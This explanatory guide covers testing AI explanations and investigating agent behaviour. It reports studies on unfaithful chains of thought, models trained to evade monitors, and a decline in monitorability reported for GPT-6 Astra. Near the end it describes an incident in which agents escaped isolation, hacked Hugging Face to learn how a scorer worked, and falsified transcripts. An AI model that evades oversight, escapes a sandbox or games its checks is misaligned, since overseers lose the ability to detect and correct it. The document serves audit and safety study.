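| Rank agreement | Share that are in both lists at the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that are in both lists with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same sign and the same position | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of features that are in the same order | 0.80 |
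| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole order | 0.80 |

A vendor could report 80% or 0% agreement between these two explanations, depending on the measure. Even the overlap of 0.67 means little, because two random lists of three features out of five would share 60% of their entries on average. The table also doesn't show the conflict that would matter most to the applicant, which is over her income. SHAP scores it at −1, meaning it lowered her risk, while LIME scores it at +3, meaning it raised her risk. The sign measure leaves this out because it covers only SHAP's top three features, and income isn't one of them.

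Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed, across different kinds of model and data. They also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participant either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Methods may disagree simply because they use different baselines, because one explains log-odds and another explains probabilities, or because one has too few samples. The team should rule out these causes first. If the conflict remains, running the model on altered inputs is a better way to settle it than a vote among methods.

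Agreement between explanation methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because methods that share a flaw can agree and be wrong. The impossibility theorem also applies to complete, linear methods even when they agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree about them. This may produce models that are easier to explain, but agreement is no longer an independent check once a developer has trained for it.

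### Ask people to predict the model

None of these tests shows whether an explanation helps anyone anticipate the model. Hase and Bansal designed an experiment to measure this directly. In their forward test, each participant went through four stages:

1. Study 16 examples with the correct answers and the model's outputs, but no explanations.
2. Predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
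3. Study the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. Predict the model's output for the inputs from stage 2 again.

In the counterfactual test, participants predicted the output for an edited input, once without an explanation of the original output and once with it.

These tests were stricter than earlier ones in several ways. In the forward test, the researchers explained different examples from the ones they asked about, because an explanation often gives away the output it explains. LIME, for instance, reports a predicted probability. The researchers also chose examples so that the model was wrong as often as it was right, which kept participants from scoring well just by knowing the correct answers. Participants had to answer every question, because a method could look good if people answered only the easy ones.

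The researchers collected 2,166 responses in 39 tests. The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and some took part twice. One model judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other predicted from census-style records whether someone earned more than $50,000. Besides LIME, the researchers tested four explanations:

- Anchor gives a rule that nearly guarantees the model's output.
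- Prototype shows the most similar stored example.
- Decision boundary shows a series of edits that reverses the output.
- Composite combines all of the others.

Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". This table shows the ratings and the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Explanation | Rating, reviews | Change, reviews | Rating, income | Change, income |
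|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | +1.0 | 5.36 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | 3.86 | +1.7 | 4.99 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | +3.7 | 4.20 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | 3.85 | −1.9 | 4.61 | +5.3 |
| Composite | 4.47 | +3.8 | 5.10 | +0.3 |

Without explanations, participants were correct about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on income. Only LIME's gain on the income data was statistically significant, with a margin of error of ±8.8 points. When the researchers grouped the results by type of test instead, Prototype improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points, with a margin of ±8.6. Two of the 20 comparisons were therefore positive, and about one would be likely by chance even if no explanation worked. The LIME result is more convincing, but it needs repeating.

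The table shows why ratings are a poor way to test an explanation. Composite had the second-highest rating on the income data but almost no effect on participants' accuracy. LIME had the highest rating on the film reviews but raised accuracy by only one point. Hase and Bansal also checked whether individual participants did better after explanations they rated highly. For reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. There may be a small link, but nobody could use it to choose between two explanations.

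In the forward test, participants studied the examples a second time when they got the explanations, so some of any gain could come from the extra study. *Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies* (Yeung, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) has a larger version of this problem. In that study, 488 people recruited online predicted how a model would classify handwritten Japanese characters and received five rounds of explanations. Scores rose above their starting level, with high variance, but every group received explanations and answered questions about the same 12 images in each round, so practice may account for part of the rise. In both designs, a separate group that went through the same rounds without explanations would show how much of the gain came from repetition.

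### Let people edit the input

Predicting a model's output after seeing a few examples may be too hard a task to show what people have learned. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) therefore added an easier task. Its 173 participants read hotel reviews, guessed whether a model would call each one genuine or fake, and then edited the review to make the model less confident without changing the reviewer's opinion of the hotel. In the training rounds they saw explanations, which changed as they typed. In the test rounds they saw the model's output but no explanations.

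The main model was BERT, a neural network for text that was in wide use at the time. These are the results for it:

| Explanation in the training rounds | Correct guesses | Reviews flipped in training | Reviews flipped in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Word weights from a simple imitation of BERT | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
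| The same weights, plus a list of the strongest words | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

None of the explanations clearly improved participants' guesses. This is a stronger negative result than Hase and Bansal's, because participants could try any edit and see the model's output. They also paid attention to the explanations, since around 40% of their edits were to words in the most strongly highlighted fifth.

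Integrated gradients helped people edit reviews to change BERT's classification while the highlights were on the screen, but not after the highlights were removed. Only a global explanation produced a clear gain that lasted. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT on about 13,700 extra reviews and listed the 20 words that most strongly suggested each class. Participants who had seen the list changed the classification of 31.6% of the test reviews, compared with 12.4% for those who had seen no explanation.

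These participants had learned which words moved BERT's output, but they were no better at guessing how BERT would classify a new review. A review contains many words that move the output in different directions, and the list doesn't show their combined effect. Similarly, a bank's explanation might teach an applicant how to improve a score but not how to tell whether they will get the loan. A test should therefore measure the skill the explanation is supposed to provide.

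### Simple models can hide their mistakes

If explanations of complex models help so little, a bank might prefer a model that people can read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) reports experiments on this with 3,800 participants. The models they used behaved identically but differed in how many features they showed and whether participants could see how they worked.

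According to Arora and colleagues, participants in a study of models that estimated property prices were better at predicting a model's outputs when it had few features and they could see its workings. They could predict the outputs of a model with two features but not one with eight.

Participants who could see inside the model were better at predicting what it would do, but no better at following it when it was right to do so. They were also worse at noticing when it made a sizable mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A loan officer busy checking a scorecard's arithmetic, for example, could overlook an income with an extra zero. A test of explanations should therefore include some serious mistakes and measure how many people catch them.

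### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can explain its own answer in words, which readers can follow without knowing what an attribution is. The explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but it could still help people predict the model's next answer. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, using yes/no general-knowledge questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

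GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 answered questions and explained their answers. Some explanations were chains of thought written before the answer, and others were justifications written after it. A judge then saw the question, the model's answer and a related follow-up question, and predicted the model's answer to the follow-up, first without the explanation and then with it.

Two other language models did most of the judging, which allowed thousands of trials. Chains of thought raised the accuracy of the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by 0.30, and justifications raised it by 0.32. For the stronger judge, GPT-4.1, the gains were 0.15 and 0.16. Chains of thought therefore had no advantage over justifications. The stronger judge gained less because it already predicted fairly well without explanations.

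The size of the 0.30 gain depends on the scoring, which counted a judge's choice not to guess as a wrong answer. The following results are for GPT-4's chains of thought, with follow-up questions that GPT-4 wrote.

| | Weaker judge, without | Weaker judge, with | Stronger judge, without | Stronger judge, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions on which it guessed | 57% | 91% | 77% | 92% |
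| Accuracy when it guessed | 84% | 88% | 86% | 88% |
| Accuracy over all questions | 48% | 81% | 66% | 81% |

The weaker judge's overall accuracy rose by 33 points, but it would have gained about 29 points by guessing more often at the same accuracy. Most of the improvement therefore came from answering more often rather than predicting better. The extra guesses still had some value, because most of them were right.

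The gains also varied with the follow-up questions. Language models wrote some of the questions, and others were made with fixed kinds of edit, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact. For GPT-4's chains of thought, the stronger judge gained 23 points on questions with a changed quantity but 1 point on questions with an added fact, because it already got 82% of those right. A vendor that chose the questions could report almost any gain between those two.

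Explanations did help with one error: judges tend to assume that the model will repeat its original answer. When that answer was wrong and language models had written the follow-ups, GPT-4's explanations made both judges predict it 20 to 30 percentage points less often.

Hong and Roth also tested 28 student volunteers, using GPT-4's explanations and 50 starting questions with seven follow-ups each. The volunteers had to make a guess every time. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth call the gain in accuracy modest, but with 100 questions of each type it could easily be chance. It is also far too small to justify the increase in confidence.

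The volunteers' comments help explain this. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up, and misled people when they contained a convincing but irrelevant detail. After reading that mail carriers have safer jobs than some other workers, one volunteer inferred what the model would answer about police officers. Explanations were also little use when the follow-up removed the original obstacle. GPT-4's answer was that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars couldn't replace bowling pins, partly because of their shape and weight. The follow-up was about Oscars altered to match pins in size, shape and weight, which the explanation didn't cover.

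The language models' predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, compared with about half the time for coin tosses. A vendor that tests its explanations on a model judge therefore learns little about what its customers would predict from them. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the gains may be larger or smaller when newer models write the explanations or act as the judge.

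### A sample test plan

If the bank wants to show its loan officers SHAP scores beside each decision to help them know what to expect from the model, it should write down the whole test plan, including the pass marks, before collecting any results. Otherwise somebody will be able to choose a measure afterwards on which the scores did well.

The bank runs the tests on the model first. The pass marks here are examples, and a bank with more features or higher stakes would choose its own.

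| Test | Control | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the attributions with 10 random seeds | The same model and applications each time | The top three features stay the same for 95% of applications |
| Shuffle the labels and retrain, 10 times | The working model | The average signed rank correlation with the original scores is between −0.2 and 0.2 |
| Plant a processing code | A model trained with random codes | The code comes top in 95% of cases when the model uses it, and in at most 5% when it doesn't |
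| Compare SHAP with LIME | The same baseline and output scale | The methods give the same sign to every feature that scores more than 2 points |

Failing the comparison with LIME would be a reason to investigate, while failing any of the others would be a reason to stop. If the scores pass, the bank moves on to its officers:

1. Assign 52 officers at random to two equal groups.
2. Have both groups study 16 past decisions and then predict the model's decision on 32 new applications.
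3. Have both groups study the same 16 decisions again. One group now sees the SHAP scores, and the other sees only the decisions, which controls for the extra practice.
4. Have both groups predict 32 more applications, without SHAP scores. Half of these are edited versions of the 16 decisions they studied.
5. Ask for a confidence rating with every prediction.
6. Finally, give both groups 10 applications with the model's decisions, and give the SHAP group the scores as well. Five contain a serious error, such as an income with an extra zero, and the officers have to say which decisions they would query.

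The new applications should be *held-out cases*, which nobody has used to train the model, tune the explanations or teach the officers. Half should be refusals. The bank can ask an experienced underwriter to judge each application, then choose cases so that the model and the underwriter disagree on half of them. An officer who ignores the model and uses ordinary judgement will then score about 50%. Hase and Bansal balanced their cases by whether the model was right, but the bank can't do this because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

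To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 65% to 75%, the bank needs about 325 answers per group if every answer is independent. But answers from the same officer tend to be similar, and even a slight correlation of 0.05 raises the number to about 830 per group, or 26 officers answering 32 questions each.

The explanation passes if it meets three conditions:

- In the second round of predictions, the group that saw the scores is more accurate, and the 95% interval for the difference lies entirely above zero. With these numbers, that takes a difference of about seven points.
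- Its confidence has not risen on the questions it gets wrong.
- It catches at least as many of the serious errors as the other group.

If the explanation fails, the bank could give the officers a tool for changing an application and rerunning the model, and test it the same way. If the explanation passes, the result applies only to this model, these officers and this mix of applicants. The tests on the model are easy enough to repeat every time the bank retrains it, and the officers' test is worth repeating when the model's features or the applicants change substantially.

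## How to explain what a language model or agent did

The tests described so far suit a model that returns one score or one decision. A language model may return a thousand words. An agent, which is a language model that takes actions through tools over many steps, may change several records before anyone looks, so explaining what it did resembles investigating an accident.

Suppose the bank's agent takes loan applications by chat. A customer writes, "I got the term wrong. Can we start again with five years instead of three?" The agent tries to edit her application, but the bank's records tool returns "Edit failed: record locked. Withdraw the application to make changes." The agent writes "I need to withdraw this first" and withdraws the application. The customer loses the interest rate the bank had reserved for her, and she complains.

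### Why a score for each word is little help

A feature attribution divides up a single number, but a language model calculates new probabilities for every *token* (a word or piece of a word) it writes. For a prompt x and an answer y with T tokens, the probability of the whole answer is given by

log p(y | x) = Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the T tokens. With a 2,000-token prompt and a 300-token answer, scoring every prompt token against every answer token produces 600,000 scores. An analyst can add them up to get one score per prompt token, but those scores explain the exact wording. A polite refusal and a curt one have different probabilities, so the totals mix the reasons for refusing with the reasons for being polite.

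The formula also includes the model's own earlier tokens. An attribution for the agent's call to the withdrawal tool would probably give a high score to the sentence "I need to withdraw this first". The score would be correct, but the bank wants to know why the agent wrote that sentence.

Tools also make an agent's actions harder to explain. If the customer had phrased her request differently, the agent might have called a different tool and received a different reply, which would have changed everything after that. An attribution for the last step treats the earlier replies as fixed inputs, so it misses any effect that passed through the bank's records system.

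Scores still work when the output is one label, such as "complaint" or "not a complaint". They can also help when each feature is a large piece of the input, such as a whole document. An analyst can leave out a document and see whether the answer changes, but this is close to rerunning the model, which gives better evidence.

### Preserve the record and build a timeline

The bank should first save everything it would need to repeat the episode:

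- the full prompt, including the bank's standing instructions, and every message from the customer
- every tool call and reply, with times
- the chain of thought as the model wrote it, if the supplier provides it, and not just a summary
- the exact model version and its settings, including how much randomness it uses
- the agent's permissions, and the state of the records it could read or change

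It should do this on the day of the complaint, because suppliers retire models and systems delete old logs. It should also keep the master copy somewhere the agent can't write to.

The next step is to build a timeline that separates what the agent received, wrote and did, because these are different kinds of evidence. The records system's log shows that the agent withdrew the application at 14:07, while the chain of thought shows only the text the model wrote beforehand.

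METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, has proposed questions for investigators. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these include which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning changed, and whether it took steps to deceive people. Others concern root causes, such as whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents on two scales: how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended limits, and what it did to avoid detection. The bank's agent would score low on both because it followed a tool's advice and told the customer what it had done.

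### Test rival explanations by rerunning

At least five explanations fit the bank's timeline. The agent may have interpreted the customer's words "start again" as a request to withdraw. It may have treated the tool's reply as an instruction. The bank's prompt includes a rule never to leave a customer with two open applications, which may have led the agent to close one. The supplier updated the model last month, which may have changed the agent's behaviour. Or the agent may do this occasionally because its output is partly random.

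Each explanation predicts something different about a rerun. The bank restores the record up to the tool's reply, connects the agent to copies of its tools so that it can't affect real customers, and lets it continue 50 times. It then changes one thing and repeats the process. These are invented results:

| What the bank changed | Withdrawals in 50 reruns | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 24–50% |
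| The tool's reply now reads only "Edit failed" | 1 | 0.4–11% |
| The rule about two open applications is gone | 7 | 7–26% |
| The customer writes "change it" instead of "start again" | 17 | 22–48% |
| The previous model version runs instead | 16 | 21–46% |
| The sentence "I need to withdraw this first" stays in the record | 49 | 90–100% |

The tool's reply mattered most, and the bank's rule probably added to its effect. The customer's wording and the update made no detectable difference, though 50 reruns may be too few to detect a small one. The last row shows that the agent was almost certain to withdraw the application once it had written that sentence.

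In 50 reruns with nothing changed, the agent kept the application open 32 times. The bank has therefore explained why a withdrawal was likely, but not why it happened to this particular customer. The bank can still test a prediction from this explanation, which is that withdrawals in this situation should become rare if it shortens the tool's reply.

Reruns have weaknesses. The copied tools may behave differently from the real ones, and oddities in an edited record may change the model's behaviour. If two causes can each produce the behaviour alone, removing either one may change nothing, so the bank should then remove both together.

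### What a chain of thought is worth as evidence

The chain of thought is the quickest evidence to read, but also the easiest to trust too much. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) measured how often it leaves out something that changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, two models that write out long reasoning, were given each multiple-choice question twice, once on its own and once with a hint pointing to a particular answer.

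The researchers used six kinds of hint. One was a statement that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another presented the answer as information obtained through unauthorised access. When the model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint.

| Share of chains of thought that acknowledged the hint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
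|---|---|---|
| All six kinds of hint | 25% | 39% |
| Hints that involved improper behaviour | 20% | 29% |

Claude's unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than its faithful ones, at about 2,060 tokens compared with about 1,440. Both models also acknowledged hints less often on harder questions.

The researchers then trained a model by rewarding correct answers on tasks that required more reasoning. Faithfulness rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on the other. In a separate experiment, they trained models in six environments that rewarded a wrong answer if it matched a planted clue. The models learned to exploit the clue on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

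So if a chain of thought doesn't mention a factor, that is only weak evidence that the factor had no influence. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 50% chance that a customer's nationality influenced an answer. If the model would mention nationality 25% of the time when it mattered, and never when it didn't, then a chain of thought that omits it lowers the probability only to 43%. A mention would be a much better lead, but the bank should still confirm it with reruns.

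These figures may understate how much a model's written reasoning reveals on long tasks. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, but it may be unable to carry out a complicated plan without writing out the steps. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) made this argument in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, and found that the written reasoning revealed much more when the model needed it to do the task.

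*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests for unfaithful reasoning with ordinary questions instead of planted hints. It looks for inconsistencies, such as a model justifying the same answer to two questions that logically require opposite answers. It found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

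An investigator can also test one chain of thought directly. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If the agent reaches the same decision after the investigator reverses a key step in its reasoning, that step probably didn't produce the decision.

### Monitorability, and the decline reported for GPT-6 Astra

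*Monitorability* is how well someone reading a model's reasoning can detect what they need to know, such as whether the model is breaking a rule. It differs from faithfulness because, as *Lie to Me* notes, a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves key factors out of its reasoning.

In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers helped write a paper that described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model (*Safety overview*, 2026). It said Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*,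 calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it across most output lengths.

OpenAI notes that its findings come largely from adversarial tests in which it instructed Astra to avoid detection, and Astra sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour.

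That last comparison is hard to interpret. If the flags depended partly on what the monitor read in the chain of thought, a less monitorable model would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. Evidence from the model's actions would help show whether it behaved better or was just harder to monitor. OpenAI concludes that it needs auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

Future designs could make the problem worse. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which pass their calculations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between one written token and the next. The safety experts Fortune spoke to feared that other companies would copy and extend this design until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. They did not necessarily blame the design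 for the problems with Astra.

### How researchers look inside a model

Someone with access to a model's internals can look for evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. As the model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. A single number usually responds to many unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to describe the activations as combinations of simpler patterns. They call these patterns features, but we call them *internal features* to distinguish them from input features such as income.

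In simplified form, the second network represents a list of activations h as

h ≈ Σ aᵢ dᵢ

where dᵢ is the pattern for internal feature i and aᵢ is how strongly it is active. Training rewards the second network for matching the original closely while keeping most of the aᵢ at zero. Researchers label each internal feature by reading the texts that activate it most, and one might respond to mentions of Texas.

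Anthropic uses such features to build *attribution graphs*, which trace how a model got from one prompt to one output:

1. Run the model on the prompt and find the active internal features.
2. Calculate each feature's direct influence on later features and on the output. This is its activation multiplied by the strength of the connection.
3. Add an error term for whatever the second network failed to reproduce.
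4. Keep the strongest connections and group similar features together.
5. Suppress or replace a group inside the original model, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The fifth step matters most because the first four produce only a hypothesis. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. They replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step.

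The same research found cases where the model described its own reasoning inaccurately. To add 36 and 59, it used one path to estimate the approximate total and another to work out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. In another case, the user suggested an answer to a calculation that the model couldn't do. The graph showed that the model worked backwards from the suggestion to find an intermediate figure that would produce it, although its written reasoning looked like an ordinary calculation.

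A July 2026 paper by Gurnee and others is about verbalizable representations, the internal states that a model can put into words. Other internal states won't appear in its chain of thought, so an investigator would have to look for them in the activations.

### How much these methods account for

Attribution graphs explain only part of what a model does. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the corresponding parts of an 18-layer research model with their second network in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), the companion paper on methods. The resulting model chose the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. The graphs include error terms to make up the difference, but nobody can say what those terms represent.

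The method also doesn't explain the model's *attention*, which determines which earlier tokens the model draws on at each point. A graph can therefore show what information moved from one token to another without showing why the model drew on the earlier one. The interventions are also often much stronger than anything that occurs naturally, so the model may respond in ways it normally wouldn't. Interventional Shapley values have a similar problem, because they can depend on the model's outputs for impossible applicants.

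Scale is the most practical obstacle. Anthropic said in 2025 that people needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. An agent's record can be millions of tokens long, so an investigator would have to rerun the agent to find the decisive step, then examine only that one. In the bank's case, that step would come just after the tool's reply. The bank would also need access to the model's activations. Companies that sell models through an online interface generally don't give customers this access.

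### Whether internal evidence can support an assurance

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the optimistic case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compares the eventual goal to a brain scan that could reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, and sets a target of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Some experimental evidence supports this view. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had access to neither, failed. This doesn't show how much the internals contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data.

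Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, disagrees in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He thinks looking inside models is worthwhile as one safeguard among several, but that no current approach is reliable enough to depend on alone. His team had reported disappointing results that year. Internal features were worse at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar kinds of data than a *probe*, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations.

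Much of this disagreement comes from the difference between finding something and showing that it isn't there. If suppressing an internal feature stops the agent withdrawing applications in repeated trials, the bank has useful evidence about that behaviour. But failing to find a feature for deception doesn't show that a model has no tendency to deceive, because the feature might be in a part of the computation that the method fails to reproduce. A supplier can therefore support a claim about a mechanism it has tested, but not a promise that the model contains nothing dangerous.

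### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main cause was an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

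OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

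#### The records

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and raw chains of thought. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

During their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much fuller set, and the investigators checked its coverage by taking 100 random messages and trying to find out who wrote them. They traced 93 to a specific action and six more to a likely author, and from this estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Other incident investigations could use the same check, because records chosen for being suspicious can misrepresent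 what was typical.

The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had looked up the time. In tests on known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

#### The inferred motive

An agent's "motive" here means the goal it stated for an action in its written reasoning, as far as its behaviour was consistent with that goal. The two main candidate motives were stealing the test answers and learning how the automated scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues concluded that learning how the scorer worked was more important.

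They had an AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and label every reason it found. Most agents had more than one reason.

| Reason in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
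| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the system had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators warn that these two categories were often hard to separate, and that they didn't have time to inspect the labels carefully.

The context supports their conclusion. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Many agents had concluded that their own task was impossible, so they would have had no use for a solution, only for a way to fool the scorer. The agents also assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had got the answer. Much of this effort was therefore directed at a check that OpenAI had never switched on.

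The transcripts show that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

#### How confident the investigators were

Wijk and colleagues say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. It was also one of the models involved in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

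The agents had also interfered with the evidence, falsifying entries in at least 96 transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they might have missed subtler examples. They found no sign that agents had tried to manipulate their chains of thought to fool the scorer, which makes the written reasoning somewhat more credible.

The most serious gap is that nobody could rerun the main model. OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access, and said that even its own researchers couldn't use it. The conclusions about motive therefore rest on what the agents wrote and did, without experiments to show which circumstances caused the agents' behaviour. The finding that many agents sought information about the scorer seems solid, because their messages, actions and reasoning all support it, but the 60% figure is much less certain.

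The terms of access are another reason for caution. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the chains of thought. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their edits, though they stand by their findings. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have.

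#### What stayed unexplained

The investigators don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They also couldn't establish why the agents reasoned as if the scorer was likely to read their actions but not their chains of thought, or why some agents expected to find parts of the test on Hugging Face's systems.

The agreed scope excluded other questions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7–13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators did not examine how training produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents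 would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

The investigation does help somewhat with prediction. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. Someone who knew only that an agent was on the board could have predicted its behaviour fairly well without reading its reasoning. But these agents had already broken one rule by using the board, and most ran the same model on the same kind of test, so the rate may not apply elsewhere.

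Wijk and colleagues think that impossible tasks contributed by leading agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI could test this with a model it still runs, in a properly isolated copy of the system, by giving some agents only solvable tasks and others a mix of solvable and impossible ones. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training was another cause, because it had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. To test that, OpenAI would have to compare versions of a model with and without that training.

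## How to forecast and monitor behaviour in use

When the bank reran its agent 50 times from the moment the tool replied, the agent withdrew the application 18 times. If 1,000 customers reach that point next year, the bank should expect about 360 withdrawals, and probably between 240 and 500. It still can't predict whether the agent will withdraw the next customer's application. A company can be good at forecasting how often an agent will do something but very poor at predicting what it will do in a particular case.

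A rate is enough for deciding how many people to hire for the complaints desk, or whether a new version is safer than the old one. It is of little help if one failure would be a disaster. A forecast is also of little use unless somebody can check it later, so it should name the behaviour, the kind of use, the period and the range. For example, "From October to December, the agent will withdraw fewer than 5 in every 10,000 applications without the customer asking" is more useful than "The agent is reliable" because it could be shown to be wrong.

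### What a clean test result rules out

Suppose a company tests a model 10,000 times, chooses each test independently, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/10,000

If a system passes more than about 30 tests without a failure, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately the 95% upper limit on its failure rate. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. This table applies the rule to a service with 10 million uses a day.

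| Tests without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day within that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 30 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The true number of failures could be zero in every row, but 10,000 clean tests can't distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails 3,000 times a day.

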